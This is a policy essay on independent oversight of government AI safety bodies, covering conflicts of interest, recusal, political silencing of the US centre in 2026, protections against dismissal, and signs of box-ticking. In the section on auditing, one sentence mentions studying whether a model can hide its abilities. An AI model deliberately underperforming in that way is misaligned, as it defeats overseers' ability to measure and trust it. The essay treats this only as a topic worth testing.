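The best argument for giving people from AI companies a role in oversight is that a board without them may be easier for those companies to influence. Developers keep many of their methods secret, and few universities can afford to train a leading model. Someone who has helped build one may know which internal tests a developer normally runs, how long a fix should take and which results the developer probably left out. Without such a person, the board would have to ask the developer and would find it hard to tell whether the explanation was sound or just suited the developer.

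Experience inside a company also helps overseers judge how people make decisions under pressure. A former safety researcher may remember a release that went ahead before the tests were complete, and know which meeting's records to ask for. Some former employees will be tougher on their old company than an outsider would be, because they know where it has broken its own rules.

Research on drug committees gives this argument some support. Congress passed a law that in effect kept advisers with conflicts of interest off the FDA's committees. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found that members' average expertise then fell sharply and that votes for approval rose. McComas and colleagues (2005), in *Conflicted scientists*, surveyed 92 members of 11 FDA committees. Many seemed more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by those with minor conflicts.

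The advisers had an obvious interest in defending people like themselves, and a minor conflict is very different from a current job at the company under review. Their argument justifies having people with laboratory experience on the board, but not letting them keep shares in a developer or giving them enough seats to decide a vote.

### What happens when five members withdraw

Recusal may let people with conflicts of interest stay on the board without their interests affecting its decisions, but only if enough other members remain to decide.

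Suppose a board has 12 seats and a quorum of eight, the minimum number who must take part in a decision. If four members withdraw because they have ties to the company under discussion, eight remain, and one further absence would prevent a decision. If five withdraw, seven remain and the board cannot decide. The table is based on each remaining member having a 90% chance of attending, independently of the others.

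| Members who withdraw | Members left | Chance of a quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 93% |
| 3 | 9 | 77% |
| 4 | 8 | 43% |
| 5 | 7 | 0% |

Conflicts of interest cause the most trouble when a decision affects the whole industry. If a board's five members each have ties to a different developer, only one has to withdraw when the board discusses a single company's model. But if the board has to decide whether developers may delay publication, all five have an interest and should withdraw, leaving no one to settle the kind of dispute that matters most.

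Lowering the quorum to five would let the remaining seven members act, but three of the board's 12 members could then decide a matter. Recusal can also remove a whole kind of expertise. If the only three machine learning researchers withdrew, the other nine members would have a quorum but might not understand the test.

The FDA can more easily spare members. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) examined 17 meetings on opioids, to which the FDA had invited an average of 29 members. Members had to sit out 15 times, about 3% of the invitations. The FDA can also appoint temporary members for a single meeting. An AI board could do the same by keeping a list of approved substitutes, who would need to declare their interests and get any necessary security clearance in advance.

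### Bans, waiting periods, disclosure and non-voting experts

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has faced a similar shortage of independent experts, because many scientists who understand food additives or pesticides have worked with the companies that make them. Under its 2017 policy, experts may not hold investments in companies affected by EFSA's work. They must generally wait two years after working for or advising a company before joining a panel on the same subject. Private companies may provide no more than 25% of the research budget that an expert manages.

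EFSA tightened its rules after earlier failures. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors examined EFSA and three other EU agencies and concluded that none managed conflicts of interest adequately. The auditors considered the rules at EFSA and the medicines agency the most advanced of the four, so a detailed policy was not enough. Their recommendations included checking candidates for conflicts before appointing them.

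The same year, the chair of EFSA's management board, Diána Bánáti, decided to take a job at the International Life Sciences Institute, which food and chemical companies helped to fund. EFSA told her the two roles were incompatible, and she resigned with immediate effect. EFSA responded better than ARIA, where Clifford remained chair for two months after resigning.

A ban makes most sense for people who currently work for AI developers, own shares in them or do paid consulting for them. It would exclude a manageable number of people, who would otherwise have to recuse themselves from many important decisions. A lifetime ban on former employees would go too far because it would exclude the people most likely to recognise a misleading explanation. It could also be used to remove people for political reasons. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* relays reports that an earlier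 head of the US centre lost the job within a week because he had once worked at Anthropic.

Waiting periods are a reasonable compromise, but AI changes so quickly that a former employee's technical knowledge could be badly out of date by the end of one. At AISI's four-month doubling rate, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow 64-fold during the two years that EFSA requires. The former employee's knowledge of how the company makes decisions would probably last longer.

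The same rapid change makes waiting periods more useful for people leaving government, because the secrets they know lose value. When the former Prime Minister Rishi Sunak took a job at Anthropic, the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that he had been without access to official information for 14 months. Officials knew of nothing specific that would give the company an unfair advantage, but found it hard to show that everything he knew was obsolete. For board members, it might be enough to wait a year before taking paid work from any developer that the safety body tests. A much longer wait could make it hard to recruit people to a part-time board.

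Disclosure is less restrictive than a ban, but it leaves the conflict in place and needs clear rules for handling conflicts once they are disclosed. GAO found that the FDA had still not finalised its guidance on financial conflicts more than 13 years after a law required it, so the public could not tell how officials decided who should not take part. A board should publish its members' declarations and the reason for each decision to let someone with a conflict take part.

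The remaining option is to let people from companies speak but not vote. EFSA does this with "hearing experts", who can answer a panel's questions but cannot help write its conclusions. FDA committees may include a non-voting industry representative, who is exempt from the usual conflict-of-interest rules. In April 2025 the FDA commissioner announced that the agency would remove these representatives wherever the law allowed, citing low public trust.

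Someone who loses their vote may keep most of their influence. Kanter and Mankowitz note that the FDA considers a member's contribution to the discussion more important than their vote. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* found that discussion made the FDA committees' decisions significantly more accurate, which is a good reason to hear from people who know the technology. But Gentilini and colleagues found that public speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Company experts should therefore answer questions on the record, with their ties stated, and leave before the members begin their discussion.

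A board of 12 could reserve two voting seats for former employees of AI developers who have sold their shares or, like Hogarth with Stability AI, given up any gain from those they cannot sell. It should also have at least two technical members who have never worked for one. If both former employees had to withdraw from a decision about the whole industry, the ten remaining members would still include people who could understand the technical evidence.

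## Can the government that pays for a safety body also silence it?

The government that pays for a safety body can give it orders, whereas an AI company has to win over the body or its overseers. In June 2026, the White House told the US centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models.

### The US centre in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the centre in April 2026, and the White House forced him out four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* relays the view that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science office head Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. The public learned of the invitation only in October, through Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials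 to move to White House* (2026), which summarised a report by The Information.

In May, White House officials told the centre to take down an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The officials were finishing an executive order on AI at the time, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times.

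President Trump signed the order on 2 June, telling the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, one of the two, would decide when developers and researchers could see the results. A week later the Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order.

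The centre kept testing and still published some reports. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and six days later a joint study with AISI, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both concerned Chinese models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, had written to the White House on 26 June, asking it to let the centre keep publishing "to the extent possible" and praising its comparisons of Chinese models with American ones (Budd, 2026). The letter may have had some effect, or the White House may never have objected to reports in which American models came out ahead.

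A partial halt to publication is harder to notice than a complete one. In late November the centre's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment under news and updates and gave no sign that anyone had held back other results. The page's list of the centre's tasks does not include publishing its findings.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the director of NIST took over temporarily. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick. Khanna (2026) asked for the specific justification for the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of documents about testing agreements, and the block on publishing assessments. He also asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, because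 it had reportedly stopped publishing results on that subject. He wanted answers by 1 September.

No reply from Lutnick appears to be public. Khanna could not force him to answer, because Democrats were in the minority. In a letter to Kratsios that month about a different programme, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) acknowledged that they too could not compel testimony. This will change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Lau and colleagues are already tracking lawmakers' promises to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. But Budd belonged to the majority party, and he too could only make a request.

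Others found it equally hard to get information. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in early October two Democratic senators were asking how far companies had influenced the government's new framework for testing models, which was still secret. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

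In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff were reporting informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The centre still formally belonged to the Commerce Department. Such an informal arrangement gives a committee or a court very little to examine, because it may not exist in writing.

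### The case for secrecy and the case for closeness

The June order suggests that security officials wanted the halt because criminals and foreign governments could use the centre's reports. They could learn which models were unusually good at finding software flaws, and so worth stealing or imitating, and where to attack when a safeguard had failed. Models such as Mythos had made both dangers more serious, and the centre, as a civilian agency, was used to sharing its findings with other researchers.

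This argument justifies withholding some results, but the officials reportedly halted the centre's assessments whatever they contained. The July report on Kimi K3 also weakens the argument. To show how far the Chinese model lagged, the centre published the best American models' results in the same simulated attack on a company network. They completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. If that comparison was safe to publish, summaries of many other tests probably were too.

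Some officials gave the Journal a less flattering explanation. They thought the order had assigned a new group work that the centre was already doing, and saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Both explanations could be true.

There is also a reasonable case for moving the centre closer to the president. Its distance from him did it little good in early summer. When the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre had apparently tested the technology only days before, but Transformer found that its results had little influence on the decision. The Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders had much more. A White House official told The Information that the reason for the October move was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters hope the move will also bring money,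 which the centre needs. It had about $15 million in 2026, from its $10 million budget and a share of a government loan.

AISI kept releasing test results while Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also advising the prime minister on AI. This suggests that a safety body can be close to a leader and still publish. But AISI published because ministers allowed it to, so its record doesn't show whether the arrangement would protect publication if ministers objected.

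Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The safety centre could therefore gain influence in private while telling the public less. Congress could reduce this conflict by letting the safety centre's staff brief the White House directly but leaving the decision to publish with someone outside the White House.

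### Would a legal duty have prevented this?

In its AI Action Plan of 2025, the administration had already told the centre to publish evaluations of censorship in Chinese models "as appropriate", which let officials decide whether to publish. The House bill that would establish the centre in law has the same weakness.

A firmer law might require a public summary of every assessment within 90 days, unless a named official signed a reason for the delay. The summaries could follow the format that five Democratic senators requested in an August letter about access to models. They asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Under such a law, the June instruction would have been unlawful unless officials had justified it for each test, and the centre's staff could have cited the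 law when refusing to obey.

Even this law would not have helped Burns, because a duty to publish does not protect the person who has to carry it out. The law would have covered the announcement deleted in May only if Congress had applied that duty to testing agreements as well as results.

The Pentagon's weapons testing office shows that a firm duty to publish can also fail. The office, known as the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether new weapons work and are safe for their users. The law requires it to post its yearly reports to Congress online, according to Military Times. In 2026 it removed them from the public web, including reports that had been public for years, and readers now need a Defense Department identity card to see them.

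An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That risk is plausible, and harder to address than a single dangerous report, because each document may be harmless on its own. But if the risk justifies an exception, Congress should write it, because Congress imposed the duty.

In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also ordered cuts to the office, which lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. These cuts may matter more for safety than the missing web pages, because even an office with a duty to publish cannot report results from tests it lacks the staff to run.

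The law did give Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross a legal obligation to cite when they demanded an explanation, whereas Khanna could only ask why the centre had stopped doing something it had never been obliged to do. A better law would also have made the reports harder to remove. A safety body could send each public summary to its oversight board and the legislature on the same day, with both free to publish it, so that copies would stay online if officials removed it from one website.

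### Dismissing the overseers

A president can stop a board from publishing, without breaking the law that lets it publish, by dismissing its members. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had criticised the bulk collection of telephone records, needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of the four then serving. The remaining member could not issue a report on the board's behalf.

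The law gives members of the privacy board six-year terms but does not explicitly require the president to have a reason for dismissing them. In May 2025 a federal judge still ruled two of the removals unlawful, but an appeals court then put the ruling on hold.

The Supreme Court settled a broader question on 29 June 2026 in Trump v. Slaughter. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. A 1914 law allowed the president to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he had claimed none of these. The court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three and overturned a 90-year-old precedent that had protected members of such agencies, as CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reports.

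Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials like Slaughter must answer to the president because they "exercise the president's power, not their own". Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in her dissent that the Constitution allows Congress to limit the reasons for removing them. Both passages appear in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). The ruling could affect dozens of agencies, although the court suggested that the Federal Reserve might be different, according to Business Report's *Supreme Court redefines presidential authority over independent agencies*.

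Roberts left one exception, for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". An oversight board that only investigates a safety body and publishes its conclusions might qualify. But a board that could suspend dangerous tests for 14 days, as proposed earlier, would find that much harder to argue. An American board may therefore not be able to have both the power to stop a test and protection against dismissal. Courts have not yet settled which powers would disqualify a board, so Congress would be wise to give any power to stop tests to a separate body.

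British ministers face no such constitutional rule. Parliament could limit dismissal to cases of misconduct or incapacity, though a later Parliament could repeal that protection.

### Five protections and their limits

| Protection | What it prevents | How a government could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Replacing everyone after an election | Dismissing members early, or leaving seats empty |
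| Removal only for cause | Dismissal for an unwelcome finding | Alleging misconduct, changing the law or, in the US, relying on Slaughter |
| Separate funding | Budget cuts as punishment | Withdrawing staff, offices or security clearances |
| A right to publish | A minister's veto over reports | Classifying the evidence |
| Several appointing authorities | One person choosing a majority | Waiting until allies control the others |

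The protections are much stronger together. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, combines staggered 14-year terms for its governors, a rule that the president may remove them only for cause, and funding from interest on government securities instead of money voted by Congress. Caputo (2024) argues in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that these rules stop presidents from using the bank to stimulate the economy before an election.

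Staggered terms are the easiest protection to measure. Suppose an oversight board has 12 members who serve four-year terms, and three leave every year. A new minister who starts with no allies on the board and chooses all the replacements would need three rounds of appointments to get the seven allies required for a majority.

| Yearly round | Members the new minister has chosen | Members left if the minister fills no seats |
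|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 |

The minister gets a majority in the third round. This takes three years for a minister who arrives just after a round, and slightly more than two for one who arrives just before. If a member the minister did not choose resigns early, the majority could come a year sooner, because the minister would then have chosen seven members by the second round.

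A government can silence a board faster by leaving seats empty than by filling them. If the board needs eight members for a quorum, as in the earlier example on recusal, a minister can stop it from making decisions by skipping two rounds of appointments. The rules should let members stay until their successors start. They should also bar second terms, since a member hoping for reappointment has a reason to please the minister well before the first term ends.

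All of this depends on members being hard to dismiss. A three-year term gives them little protection if the minister can remove them at will. In 2026 the Trump administration fired every member of the board that advises the National Science Foundation, according to *Dem lawmakers question Trump firing of science advisers* (Harvey, 2026). Those members served staggered six-year terms, which should have given them more protection than the imaginary board has.

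Splitting the appointments would help more than lengthening the terms. If the minister chose one of the three new members each year, and a parliamentary committee and a group of scientific academies chose the other two, the minister would have named only four of the 12 members after four years. But the academies would then become a target. In April 2026 the Republican chair of the House Science Committee questioned the "composition, objectivity, and funding" of the group behind a National Academies report on climate change (Guillén, 2026, *House Republicans target National Academies climate report*). Such questions are legitimate, but an academy that relies on government contracts may hesitate to nominate a critic after facing them.

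### What if governments approve the text?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, openly gives governments a say in the wording of its summaries for policymakers. Scientists write a long report and a short summary. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line and must agree on every sentence, while the scientists check that each change is consistent with the long report. Delegates accept the long report as a whole, without editing it line by line.

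In 2014, governments used this power to remove figures grouping countries' emissions by income from one summary, because the grouping had implications for who should pay to cut emissions. The material remained publicly available in the underlying report. Agreeing to each sentence of a summary also makes it hard for a government to dismiss it as the work of campaigners.

This would be a poor model for test results. Well over a hundred governments with conflicting interests have to agree on the IPCC's summary, so none can write it alone, although each can delay it. A national safety body has only one government, so no other government could object if a minister edited its summary. The IPCC also assesses research that others have mostly already published. If a minister cuts a sentence about an unreleased AI model, the public may have no other way to learn what it contained.

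Part of the process is still worth copying. A minister could propose changes to a safety body's summary at a recorded meeting, and the scientists could reject any that did not match the full results. The oversight board would keep both versions.

### An institute that lives on its own money

In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Scott Wallsten (2026), head of the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, proposes avoiding government altogether. He wants a research institute with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of around $12 million a year. It would be located away from political capitals and funded by an endowment that the donors could not take back. The scholars would choose their own subjects, such as whether companies' safety rules really constrain them or what went wrong in a particular incident.

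He bases his case partly on what happened to other institutions. The first American AI Safety Institute lasted less than two years before a new administration repurposed it. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, so being part of a university does not always protect an institution either. Wallsten thinks industry-funded bodies drift towards whatever their members can agree on.

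To spend $12 million a year at 4% of its capital, the institute would need an endowment of about $300 million, which is large but attainable. Wallsten's main historical model is the RAND Corporation, whose researchers developed many of the basic ideas of nuclear strategy after the Second World War. RAND got most of its early money from the US Air Force, which shows that good work is possible without an endowment, at least while the sponsor is patient.

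No president could silence this institute by cutting its budget, but the institute could not replace the US centre. Wallsten stresses that it would study the behaviour of companies and governments, so it would not need access to companies' models. Another organisation would still have to test whether a new model can help a novice make a virus, which would require the developer's cooperation and probably secret government information. Endowing a testing organisation would also cost far more. At the same 4%, covering AISI's budget of £66 million a year would take an endowment of £1.65 billion.

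Endowing only the oversight board would be much cheaper. A part-time board with a few technical staff might cost £2 million a year, which would require an endowment of £50 million. The government could still cut the safety body's budget, but the board could tell the public what work the cut had stopped without risking its own funding. The board would still need a legal right to see the safety body's documents.

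### The democratic objection

Voters can remove a government that runs a safety body badly, but if a board of scientists can defy ministers and nobody can dismiss it, voters who dislike the result have no remedy. Roberts's reasoning in Slaughter is a version of this objection, but the objection does not depend on American law. Scientists can have political aims, and ministers may know of a threat that explains an order to keep quiet.

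Caputo supports independent safety teams inside AI companies, but recognises that the case is different in government. A company's managers want profit, which may conflict with public safety, so it makes sense to protect a safety team from them. A government is already supposed to serve the public, and insulating officials from the government can slow decisions that voters elected it to make.

One reply is to protect a safety body's findings but not its priorities. An election gives a government the right to decide how much risk to accept, but no special knowledge of how large the risk is. Ministers would still set the body's budget, choose the risks it studied and decide what to do about the results. Peter Kyle, for example, could still have narrowed AISI's remit in 2025. But ministers could not change or suppress the result of a finished test, except for a stated security reason that someone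 else could check.

Voters also need the findings to judge the government. The Trump administration relied mainly on voluntary commitments from AI companies. Voters judging that policy would want to know how the companies' models performed in government tests, but the officials responsible for the policy decided whether to publish the results.

In practice, a government that sets a safety body's priorities can also limit its findings. Even if Congress had required the US centre to publish every assessment, the White House could have obeyed the law and still told the centre to test only Chinese models. Every published result would have been accurate. The board would therefore need to see a list of the tests that the body's scientists had proposed and ministers had rejected, and be free to publish it.

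It should also remain possible to dismiss board members, since a board can become lazy or partisan. A legislature could remove a member by a two-thirds vote after publishing its reasons. A government with a narrow majority would then need some opposition votes, but the legislature could still remove a board that had lost the confidence of both sides.

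## How does oversight become box-ticking, and how can that be detected?

A board's oversight can become box-ticking even if nobody has captured or silenced the board. Two theories, one from sociology and one from accounting, explain how this can happen among people who are trying to do their jobs properly.

### Structures that exist for appearances

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt committees and procedures because people expect a respectable organisation to have them. They bring money and public confidence, whether or not they improve the work. Since the expected procedures often get in the way of the work, organisations tend to keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. In their example, hospitals present themselves as treating patients and try to ignore how many they cure.

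Decoupling is most likely where outsiders find the results hard to judge. Customers can inspect a car, but the work of research units and government offices is much harder to evaluate, and a safety body is usually both.

Suppose a safety body sends its board 200 pages the day before a meeting. At two minutes a page, reading them all would take almost seven hours, and most members have other jobs. They read only the summary and ask a few questions about it. The minutes accurately record that the board received and discussed the papers, but not how little of them the members read.

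The staff may have sent the papers late only because they were busy testing a new model, and members may say nothing because a complaint would sound like an accusation. Meyer and Rowan think such tact is common, because inspecting people's work implies they might be incompetent or dishonest. Outsiders often go along with it. A minister who wants to tell Parliament that AISI has independent oversight gains little by asking how much of the papers the members read.

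Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud. They think trusting colleagues may even be the most reasonable way to get good work done when the official rules don't suit the work. The honesty of a board's members is therefore weak evidence that the board is doing anything useful.

Their theory is a general argument with illustrations, and it cannot predict which boards' oversight will turn into box-ticking. A minister may set up a board purely for appearances and then find that its members insist on answers.

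### Checking what is easy to check

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power argued that political demands for accountability had caused auditing to spread in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Auditors cannot easily tell whether a lesson was good, so they tend to check whether the school has a system for monitoring its lessons. The school then improves its records, which may or may not improve the lessons.

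Power described two ways auditing can fail. One is decoupling, which Meyer and Rowan had already identified, where an organisation's paperwork is kept separate from its actual work. The other is what he called colonisation, where people reorganise their work around whatever the auditors measure. Colonisation would be worse for a safety body because it would change how the body runs its tests, whereas decoupling mostly wastes time on paperwork.

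A safety body's annual report might list 30 evaluations, up from 24 the year before, without showing whether any changed a decision. If next year's budget depends on the number, the director has a reason to order six quick tests of minor updates instead of one long study of whether a model can hide its abilities. The minister gave a count of this kind in 2025, saying that AISI had tested more than 30 models. The dozen or so weaknesses that OpenAI fixed before it released GPT-5 are much better evidence that AISI's testing is useful.

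The report could instead state which decision each evaluation was meant to inform and what happened next. It might show that nine evaluations led a developer to strengthen a safeguard, three led ministers to warn businesses and 18 changed nothing. Those 18 may still have been useful, since a reassuring result is valuable if someone would have acted on a worrying one. To tell which ones were useful, staff would have to write down before each test what result would change the decision.

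In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses three criticisms of his book: it relied too heavily on Britain, favoured cases where auditing had the effects he described, and never explained how auditing produced those effects. The second is the most serious, because someone who studies mainly bad audits cannot tell how common they are. Power's own view of auditing has also become more favourable. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) concludes that auditing does not inherently damage what it checks and may improve it.

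### Research ethics committees

Research ethics committees offer much more evidence about box-ticking than AI boards do, because most American research on people has needed a committee's approval for decades. These committees approve studies in advance, while an oversight board would mainly judge what a safety body had already done. But both depend on part-time members who read long technical documents and seldom see the work itself.

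In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Lee Green and colleagues (2006) describe sending one low-risk study to review committees at 43 clinics run by the US veterans' health service. They had designed the study to qualify for fast-track review.

| Committee's response | Clinics |
|---|---|
| Exempted the study from review | 1 |
| Gave it a fast-track review | 10 |
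| Required a full review | 31 |
| Rejected it as too risky | 1 |

The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. At 23 clinics, the committee demanded consent form sections that did not apply to the study. Twelve committees asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

Some variation is reasonable, because local circumstances differ and ethical questions rarely have one right answer. But all 43 clinics belonged to the same health service and were under the same federal rules. A country will probably have only one oversight board for its safety body, so nobody will see this kind of inconsistency. The board could look for it by occasionally having two groups of its members review the same file and comparing their conclusions.

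Researchers know even less about whether the committees protect anyone. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness of Research Ethics Review* (Stuart Nicholls and colleagues, 2015) screened more than 4,000 publications and found 198 relevant studies, none of which was a controlled trial of ethics review. The studies concentrated on how committees were organised and how long they took, as Power's theory would predict, since both are easy to measure. In 2023 the GAO recommended that the US health department convene experts to work out how to measure the committees' effectiveness.

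This does not show that ethics committees fail, because when one stops a dangerous study, there are no injuries to count. An oversight board would have the same difficulty proving its worth, and it would be unfair to close one merely for lack of proof.

The GAO tried a more direct test in 2009. Its investigators invented a medical device company and a risky surgical gel, then asked three commercial ethics committees to approve a trial on people. Two refused and one agreed. The health department also formally approved the fictitious company's promise to follow the ethics rules. Three committees are far too few to estimate how often such proposals get through, but the test showed which of the three had read the application critically.

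### Axon's drones

Axon, the Taser maker, had an AI ethics board that seemed to be working well. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it. The company then consulted the board about drones armed with Tasers. In May 2022 the members voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial.

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a use the board had not reviewed. The board objected publicly the same day. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project on 5 June, and nine members, a majority of the board, resigned the next day.

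Google's 2019 council collapsed over its membership before it had done any work, but Axon's board debated in detail, its members disagreed openly, and the company had followed some of its advice. Anyone checking that board for box-ticking in early 2022 would probably have been satisfied. An organisation with a good overall record of taking advice can still stop listening when it most wants to do something, so a reviewer should look separately at the few decisions on which the overseen body had the most to lose.

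The board's public objection may have helped to stop the drones, although many other people were criticising the drones. The resignations came after the pause, so they cannot have caused it. They showed the public how strongly the members felt, but they also removed most of the project's internal opponents.

A government could easily do the same. After a serious cyberattack, a minister might announce a new testing programme before the board had seen the plan. Sometimes the emergency would justify this, but the minister should then have to state publicly that the board had not reviewed the programme and set a date for the review.

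### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, is a charity that gets much of its money from the government. It does some work on AI ethics and security but is not mainly a safety body. It is still a useful case because outsiders have examined its governance repeatedly since 2023. Its trustees are a governing board. The Charity Commission's *Trustees THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* describes trustees as the people who control a charity's work and management on behalf of its beneficiaries.

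The *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), published by EPSRC, the part of the national research funder UKRI that funds the institute, includes two rather different assessments of its governance from 2023. UKRI's auditors judged that the institute had a "good governance system", with some room for improvement. A panel of outside experts called its governance structure a hindrance. Every trustee could veto a decision, and the founding universities were over-represented although they no longer paid the institute's core costs.

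The difference fits Power's argument quite well. The auditors checked whether the institute had committees, risk registers and controls, which it did, while the panel asked whether those arrangements helped it serve the whole country. The auditors were also aware of the problem, since they too wanted the founding documents rewritten.

A separate audit of the institute's spending gave only "limited assurance", partly because staff had not filled in timesheets consistently. Complete timesheets matter when a funder is paying for people's hours, but they would not have solved the panel's larger difficulty in seeing what the core funding had achieved.

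The panel made further core funding conditional on a new governance structure. In March 2024 the chief executive, Jean Innes, replied that the institute had "significantly updated and streamlined" its constitution.

By the end of that year, 93 staff had signed a letter expressing a lack of confidence in the institute's leaders. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, told the institute to focus on defence and suggested it might otherwise lose its funding. Staff then complained anonymously to the Charity Commission. According to the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*, the complaint listed eight issues, including a culture of fear and spending decisions that lacked "evidence of trustee oversight". The staff said they had already raised their concerns with the leadership, including the chair, Doug Gurr, without meaningful result.

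The institute replied that it was making "substantial organisational change". Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* reports that the institute also said UKRI had received an earlier complaint, which an independent investigation had found no reason to uphold. The allegations come from people whose jobs were at risk in a reorganisation, and they may be wrong or one-sided. Meyer and Rowan list promises of reform among the ways an organisation can cope when its official structure does not match its work. But an organisation that is really reforming would make the same promise, so the reply alone is not evidence either way.

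By 5 September the commission had opened a compliance case and Innes had announced her resignation (Civil Society, *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure*, 2025). The commission uses such cases to examine whether trustees have met their duties, and opening one does not mean they have failed.

The clearest published findings since then have come from the funder. In April 2026 an independent review found the institute's value for money and fit with national strategy "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The review called for stronger governance, two years after the institute had rewritten its constitution, and recommended "reinstating external scientific advice and scrutiny". The institute had an advisory group on science and innovation in 2023, so some outside advice had apparently lapsed while the institute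 was changing direction.

Part of the poor verdict may reflect a change in what the government wanted. The 2023 panel had supported a strategy covering health, the environment and defence, whereas the 2026 review called for a single mission centred on security and defence. Trustees who had faithfully carried out the earlier strategy would have scored badly against the new mission. By late November a further assessment had found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

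An oversight board can learn from the gap between the 2024 reply and the 2026 review. A funder can easily verify that a constitution has changed and mark the condition as met the same day. It takes a year or two to find out whether trustees then question spending more closely, and someone has to go back and check.

### Signs of box-ticking

A board or an outside reviewer could watch for five signs of box-ticking. The thresholds are suggestions, and each sign would become less reliable if people knew their budget or reappointment depended on it.

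| Sign | Worrying result | How people could game it | A way to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations that altered a decision | Below one in ten for two years | Staff put an obvious fault in a draft so that the board can correct it | Compare the draft with how staff handled similar tests |
| Time between papers and meeting | Less than a week | Staff send a thick bundle early and replace the important paper the night before | Record when each paper last changed |
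| Recorded dissents | None for two years | Members stage disagreements about trivial points | Read what each dissent was about |
| Questions raised by the board itself | Staff propose nearly every agenda item | Staff suggest questions to a friendly member | Ask members where their questions came from |
| Follow-up of earlier advice | Nobody checks after the body accepts it | Staff close an item once they have written a policy | Look at a recent test, not the policy |

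Dissents are the hardest of these to interpret, because a board that settles its disagreements through discussion may record very few, while one with two hostile factions may record dozens. It is more worrying if members disagree in private and the minutes do not show it.

Resignations can also hide a disagreement. Two trustees of the Coventry City of Culture Trust opposed a £1 million loan from the city council in 2022 and then resigned. The charity ran out of money within months. The Charity Commission did not publish *Regulator critical of former trustees at Coventry City of Culture Trust* until September 2026, after the charity's liquidation. An oversight board should publish a departing member's reasons for leaving within days if the member agrees, subject to secrecy rules.

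Follow-up is probably the hardest sign to fake, because it requires a change in the work itself. If the board had advised AISI to restrict internet access in its cyber tests, a reviewer could pick a test from the following year and check its network settings. One check is not enough, as the American nuclear safety board's long dispute over the tritium buildings shows. Safety controls that the department had improved were weaker again some years later.

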